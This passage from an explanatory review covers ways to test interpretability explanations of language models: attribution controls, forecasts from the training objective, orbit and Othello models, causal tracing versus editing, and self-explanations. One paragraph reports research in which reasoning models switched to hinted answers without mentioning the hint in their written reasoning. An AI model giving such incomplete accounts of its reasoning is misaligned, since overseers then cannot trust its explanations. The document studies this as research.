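She then had each model write more natural sentences with the same grammatical difficulty, and marked the evidence in them by hand. Perplexity fell to between 26 and 43. Finally, she had the models write sentences that name a book and its protagonist, such as "The main character of The Wonderful Wizard of Oz is Dorothy". The title was the evidence in these sentences, and perplexity was also low, between 17 and 38.

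| Model | Items | Gradient size | Gradient times input | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | BLiMP | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 | Natural grammar sentences | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2 | Books | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Mistral | BLiMP | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Mistral | Natural grammar sentences | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Mistral | Books | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| OLMo | BLiMP | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
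| OLMo | Natural grammar sentences | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| OLMo | Books | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

On BLiMP, gradient size clearly beat a random order for Llama and Mistral, but neither method helped much with OLMo. A method that works on one model may therefore fail on another of the same size. Serrano reached the same recommendations using the natural sentences, although the two methods were almost tied for Llama. On the book sentences, neither method beat a random order for Llama or Mistral, and gradient size did considerably worse.

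She concludes that the controls should involve the same kind of information as the research question. This is sensible, but the experiment does not isolate the kind of information, because other things changed too. The text before the protagonist's name averaged 18 to 28 tokens, compared with 7 to 11 in the grammar sentences. To check whether length mattered, she split the book sentences into a shorter and a longer half, and the recommendations for Llama and Mistral still differed from those for grammar. But even the shorter half may have been longer than the grammar sentences, and one model's set had only 38 sentences.

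She also changed the type of explanation and did not check the effect. For grammar she used contrastive explanations, which explain why the model gave "hasn't" a higher probability than "haven't". For books she used ordinary ones, which explain why it gave "Dorothy" a high probability. It did so partly because "main character" calls for a name. A method that ranks "character" above "Oz" may therefore have correctly found a token that the model used, but the test counts this as a mistake.

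In a contrastive version for books, the researcher could ask why the model preferred "Dorothy" to "Alice", a choice that depends much more on the title than on the words "main character". If ranking by gradient size then placed the title early, the change of question would probably explain most of the method's failure. If the ranking still did no better than a random order, the kind of knowledge would be a more likely cause, provided that the researcher had also matched sentence lengths.

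## Testing an explanation by predicting new behaviour

Planted traits and compiled circuits show whether a method works on models that researchers already understand. For an ordinary model, nobody has the right answer to compare an explanation with, but researchers can test the explanation by using it to predict how the model will behave on kinds of input that nobody has tried on it. Predicting new results is much harder than fitting existing ones, because anyone can adjust an explanation to fit results they have already seen.

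### Scoring a forecast against past accuracy

The researcher chooses kinds of input unlike those that suggested the explanation and works out how well the model would do on each if the explanation were true. She writes these forecasts down as numbers before running anything, as in a preregistered plan. She also writes down a forecast based only on the model's past accuracy. A model that usually scores 80% will often score about 80% again, so without this second forecast she could not tell whether the explanation had made her predictions more accurate.

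In an invented example, a model that checks whether a summary follows from a contract clause scores 80% on its ordinary test. The proposed explanation is that the model accepts a summary if all its words appear in the clause. Each new test item pairs a clause with either a correct summary that shortens it or a wrong summary that swaps the parties, so that the seller pays the buyer.

| | Shortened, correct (%) | Parties exchanged, wrong (%) | Mean squared error |
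|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from past accuracy | 80 | 80 | 0.108 |
| Forecast from the explanation | 95 | 20 | 0.012 |
| Model's accuracy | 92 | 35 | – |

The errors in the last column are

$$\frac{(0.80-0.92)^2+(0.80-0.35)^2}{2}\approx 0.108 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{(0.95-0.92)^2+(0.20-0.35)^2}{2}\approx 0.012.$$

Using the explanation removed about 89% of the squared error. The remaining error is too large to be mostly chance, because with 100 items of each kind, sampling noise would add only about 0.0015 on average. The model rejected more of the items with exchanged parties than it would by matching words alone, so something else also affects its answers.

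This result is evidence that the explanation contains information about the model that the model's past accuracy does not. However, a lawyer who had never heard of the explanation might have guessed that items with exchanged parties would be harder, so forecasts from experienced people are a tougher baseline than past accuracy. The result is weaker evidence that the model matches words, because a model that accepts nearly every summary would also do well on the first kind of item and badly on the second. To distinguish these possibilities, the researcher could add correct summaries written in entirely different words, like the low-overlap pairs in the earlier entailment example.

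### Forecasting errors from the training objective

An explanation can yield forecasts even if nobody has looked inside the model. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, started from the models' training task, next-word prediction on text from the internet. The most probable output for a given input is the one with the highest $P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})$, and by Bayes' rule

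$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output}).$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is in text. In a task with one right answer, such as decoding a cipher, the first factor should be zero for every wrong answer, so the second should make no difference. But a trained model only approximates the first factor. In an invented example, its estimate might be 0.6 for the right sentence and 0.1 for a similar but wrong one. If the wrong sentence is 20 times as common, the products are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the wrong sentence scores higher. McCoy's group claims only that models should behave as if they computed the two factors, not that they do.

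*Embers of Autoregression* predicted that models would do worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text, and worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones. It also predicted that unlikely inputs would reduce performance less than unlikely answers. The table shows some results for GPT-4.

| Task | Easier condition, by forecast | Accuracy (%) | Harder condition, by forecast | Accuracy (%) |
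|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher that shifts letters by 13 | Likely sentence | 51 | Unlikely sentence | 13 |
| Reverse a list of words | Likely sentence | 97 | Unlikely sentence | 53 |
| Form an acronym | First letters | 76 | Second letters | 3 |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80 | Reverse order | 32 |

Sorting numbers served as a control. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions (82% and 80%), so a general difficulty with sorting backwards does not explain its trouble sorting words in reverse alphabetical order.

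GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages enciphered with a shift of one letter and 76% with a shift of three. Someone who knew only these scores would probably have forecast about 79% for a shift of two, but GPT-4 decoded just 2%. The explanation correctly implied a drop, because shifts of one and three are common on the web and a shift of two is rare.

It also predicted what the errors would look like. When GPT-4 had to decode a sentence saying that people's names were "chanted" for security reasons, it wrote "changed" instead. On test items like this, with one improbable word in an otherwise probable sentence, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more familiar sentence more often than the correct one.

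The forecasts were sometimes wrong. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to five models and found that Claude 3 did well on some rare ciphers, and that the probability of the answer had no significant effect on its performance with acronyms. GPT-4 was better at shifts of one and three than at 13, although 13 is by far the most common. The forecasts also specified only which condition would be harder, not by how much, so nobody could calculate a squared error for them like the one in the contract example.

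McCoy's group concedes that other training objectives could have the same effects. Any system that models the distribution of text would probably favour likely sentences, and any system that learns statistically would probably do better on common tasks. The results are good evidence that the statistics of the training text matter, but they don't show that next-word prediction in particular is the reason.

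### The same forecasts for a reasoning model

These models are from 2024 and earlier. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. o1 did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

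The effect of task rarity was harder to see because o1 scored close to 100% on many rare tasks. It reappeared when the group made the tasks harder, for example by having o1 sort words that all began with "i". It also appeared in the number of tokens o1 used before answering. On acronyms, o1's accuracy was 100% for first letters and 99.9% for second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second letters. Because near-perfect scores can hide such effects, researchers who test stronger models will probably need harder items or measures of effort.

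The follow-up was a weaker test of the explanation than it may seem. Before running it, the group had reasons to expect either result, since training for reasoning might remove the effects, but earlier training on next-word prediction might preserve them. If the effects had disappeared, the group could have attributed this to the reasoning training and kept the general approach. To run a test that could disprove the explanation, someone would have to predict how much a given amount of reasoning training should shrink the gap.

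### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A model that makes excellent predictions may not have learned the laws behind the data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests this possibility with planetary orbits. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, whose planets orbited a sun according to Newton's laws. On new solar systems, the model predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

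Kepler could also predict orbits without a theory of gravity, by using ellipses. Newton's theory applies to other questions because it describes a system by its state: the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. So if the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should use this state when it learns a related task from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100 small artificial datasets in which the right output depended only on the state. On new orbits, the transformer often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

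They also fine-tuned the model to predict gravitational force, which follows the law

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the sun and the planet, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A program then searched for the formula that best described the model's predictions. For five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, and three of them did not involve distance at all. As a positive control, the researchers applied the same search to a model that received the true state as input, and it recovered Newton's law every time.

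The control shows that the search works, but not that the transformer had all the information it needed. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but a light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so a list of positions may reveal little about that mass. This could explain part of the failure across many solar systems. It explains less of the failure on our own solar system, where the model's other predictions were still poor after fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces. The transformer might also contain information about forces that brief fine-tuning does not bring out. The study therefore shows that the model did not apply Newtonian mechanics to new tasks, but not that its internal states contain nothing like a force. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes the reason for the failure as still unclear and investigates it.

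Vafa and colleagues had more success with a rival explanation in the board game Othello. Models trained on lists of moves nearly always chose a legal next move, but did not use the position of the pieces consistently when they learned new tasks. The researchers suspected that the models grouped together boards that allow the same next moves. If so, a model should treat two different boards more alike when their legal moves are the same, and all five kinds of model did. When models were fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, they often got pieces wrong, but the reconstructed board still allowed the correct next moves. The explanation also accounts for the models' success in the original task, since a model can choose a legal move without a complete record of the board.

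### Where a fact is and where to edit it

We can also use an explanation of a mechanism to predict what an intervention will do. Researchers have used causal tracing, a kind of activation patching, to find where models store facts. They add noise to the name of a subject so that the model no longer completes the fact, restore the original state at one layer, and measure how much this recovers the right answer. If the fact is stored in the layer where restoring the state has the largest effect, then changing the weights there should be the best way to replace the fact.

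Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this forecast in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They edited facts at different layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for the same fact and layer. Tracing was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit for replacing one fact with another. In one variant of the task, tracing results were related to edit success, but the edited layer alone predicted success far better.

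Causal tracing may still be right about which states carry the fact in an ordinary run. But it was wrong to also assume that the best place to change a fact is where the model normally carries it. An edit elsewhere could override the fact later in the run, or work through a pathway that the model does not normally use, as Makelov's group suggested.

### A model's account of its own reasoning

A language model can also write an explanation of its answer, and reasoning models write long ones before they answer. These explanations may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer, so it is safer to treat them as hypotheses about the model and test them on altered inputs.

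Suppose a model rejects a loan application and writes that the applicant's income is too low. A researcher then submits one copy with only the income raised and another with only the home town changed. If the explanation is right, raising the income should reverse the decision and changing the town should not. She also resubmits the original several times, since the decision might change by chance.

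To measure counterfactual simulatability, an observer reads a model's explanation of one answer and predicts the model's answers to related inputs. The score depends on how often those predictions are right. The model's answers don't have to be correct, because a good explanation should also help the observer predict the model's mistakes. Earlier tests asked observers to predict the same answer that the explanation was about, so they had to correct for leakage, where the explanation reveals that answer.

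The experiment also needs to control for the observers' own knowledge. Suppose observers predict 60% of the loan decisions correctly without an explanation and 75% with the model's explanation. If they reach 74% with an explanation written by a different model, nearly all of the gain probably comes from general information about loans rather than information specific to the model that made the decisions.

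A model's explanation of its answer often leaves out something that changed the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned using the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. These rates come from two early-2025 models and hints placed in the question on purpose, and may differ for influences that arise in ordinary use. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also found that DeepSeek-R1's final answer does not always follow from the reasoning before it.

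An incomplete explanation can still improve forecasts. *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites 2026 work by Mayne and colleagues, which found that models' explanations of themselves improved forecasts. Suppose a model's explanation correctly lists income as a factor in its loan decisions but omits the applicant's home town, which also matters. An observer would then forecast most decisions better but miss those that depend on home town, which a regulator might care about. Researchers should therefore report how much an explanation improves forecasts for each kind of change to the input, as well as on average.

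### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, a May 2026 position paper by Lee, Liu and colleagues, argues that claims about how models work should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. If a claim is falsifiable, engineers can try to repair a fault by changing the component the claim identifies, and see whether they were wrong. A claim is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism across runs and slightly altered inputs, and engineers can then use it to detect when a model reached a right answer by a faulty route. If a claim is predictive, they can use it to look for failures that nobody has seen.

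The paper illustrates the third use with a hypothetical case in which nobody has yet discovered gender bias in machine translation. A researcher notices an overlap between a model's internal states for professions and those for gender. She predicts that the model will mistranslate sentences about female doctors, and writes a test to check. Lee and colleagues add that she must commit to a particular measure of overlap, such as the angle between two directions, because different measures would lead her to predict different failures.

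They rate four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that experts have chosen, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray, and then bases its answer on them. Experts can correct a concept and see the answer change, but the concepts rarely transfer to other tasks.

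The standards are sensible, but the ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they apply to methods, although only claims can be falsified. Attention is rated "no" for falsifiability, yet Serrano and Smith turned a vague belief about attention weights into a claim that their deletion experiments could contradict. Similarly, researchers can use a probe to support a precise forecast or a vague explanation.

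Work on natural language inference (NLI) shows why explanations should be tested by their predictions. Researchers found that a classifier could often label sentence pairs after seeing only one of the two sentences, which suggested that ordinary NLI models were using the same shortcut. Later work by Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), cited by Lee and colleagues, found that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily rely on it. The presence of the shortcut in the data was, on its own, a poor basis for predicting what the models would do.

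### Whether scores and scale forecast better

A sceptic can object that there are easier ways to forecast a model's behaviour. Past scores are easy to look up, and performance often changes smoothly as models get larger. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. In the fine-tuning experiments by Domingues and colleagues, the smaller model of a family was a good guide to the larger one. In the study by Hase and colleagues, the layer of an edit predicted the edit's success better than the more elaborate tracing results did.

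The objection is strong when new inputs and models resemble earlier ones, but weaker when the new inputs lack something the earlier ones always had. A forecast of GPT-4's score on the shift of two, based on its scores on neighbouring ciphers, was wrong by nearly 80 points, and measuring those scores more precisely would not have helped. A record of scores could have covered this case only if someone had already thought to test rare shifts.

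Ning and colleagues made the closest direct comparison, although they studied explanations of planned experiments rather than of language models. AI agents explained why a change to a machine-learning system should affect its results, and a language model forecast the size of the effect. In 72 cases about predicting the toxicity of molecules, DeepSeek V4 Pro's average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.0206 when it was given only a plain description of the experiment, 0.0204 when given the description and the matching explanation, and 0.0202 when given the description and an explanation written for another case.

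The explanations only made the forecaster more consistent. The average difference between two forecasts of the same result fell by 64.5% with the matching explanation and by 59.1% with the other one. Judging the explanations by this agreement would therefore have overstated their usefulness.

When the researchers gave the forecaster a correct account of a known mechanism as a positive control, the average error fell by 2.6 percentage points. The forecaster could therefore use a good explanation, so the failure seems to lie at least partly in the agents' explanations. The comparison between matching and mismatched explanations is less clear. In the toxicity study, both explanations concerned the same task and the same change and differed only in the random seed, so the wrong one may have fit nearly as well as the right one.

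Ning and colleagues used a plain description as their baseline, so their study doesn't show whether an explanation of a language model improves on predictions made from the model's scores and size. A fairer test would give two groups of forecasters the same record of past scores, including results from smaller models, and give only one group the explanation. Both groups would forecast the model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of input. If the sceptic is right, they should do about equally well on both kinds. If explanations are worth the effort, the group with the explanation should do clearly better on the unfamiliar inputs, even if it does no better on the familiar ones.
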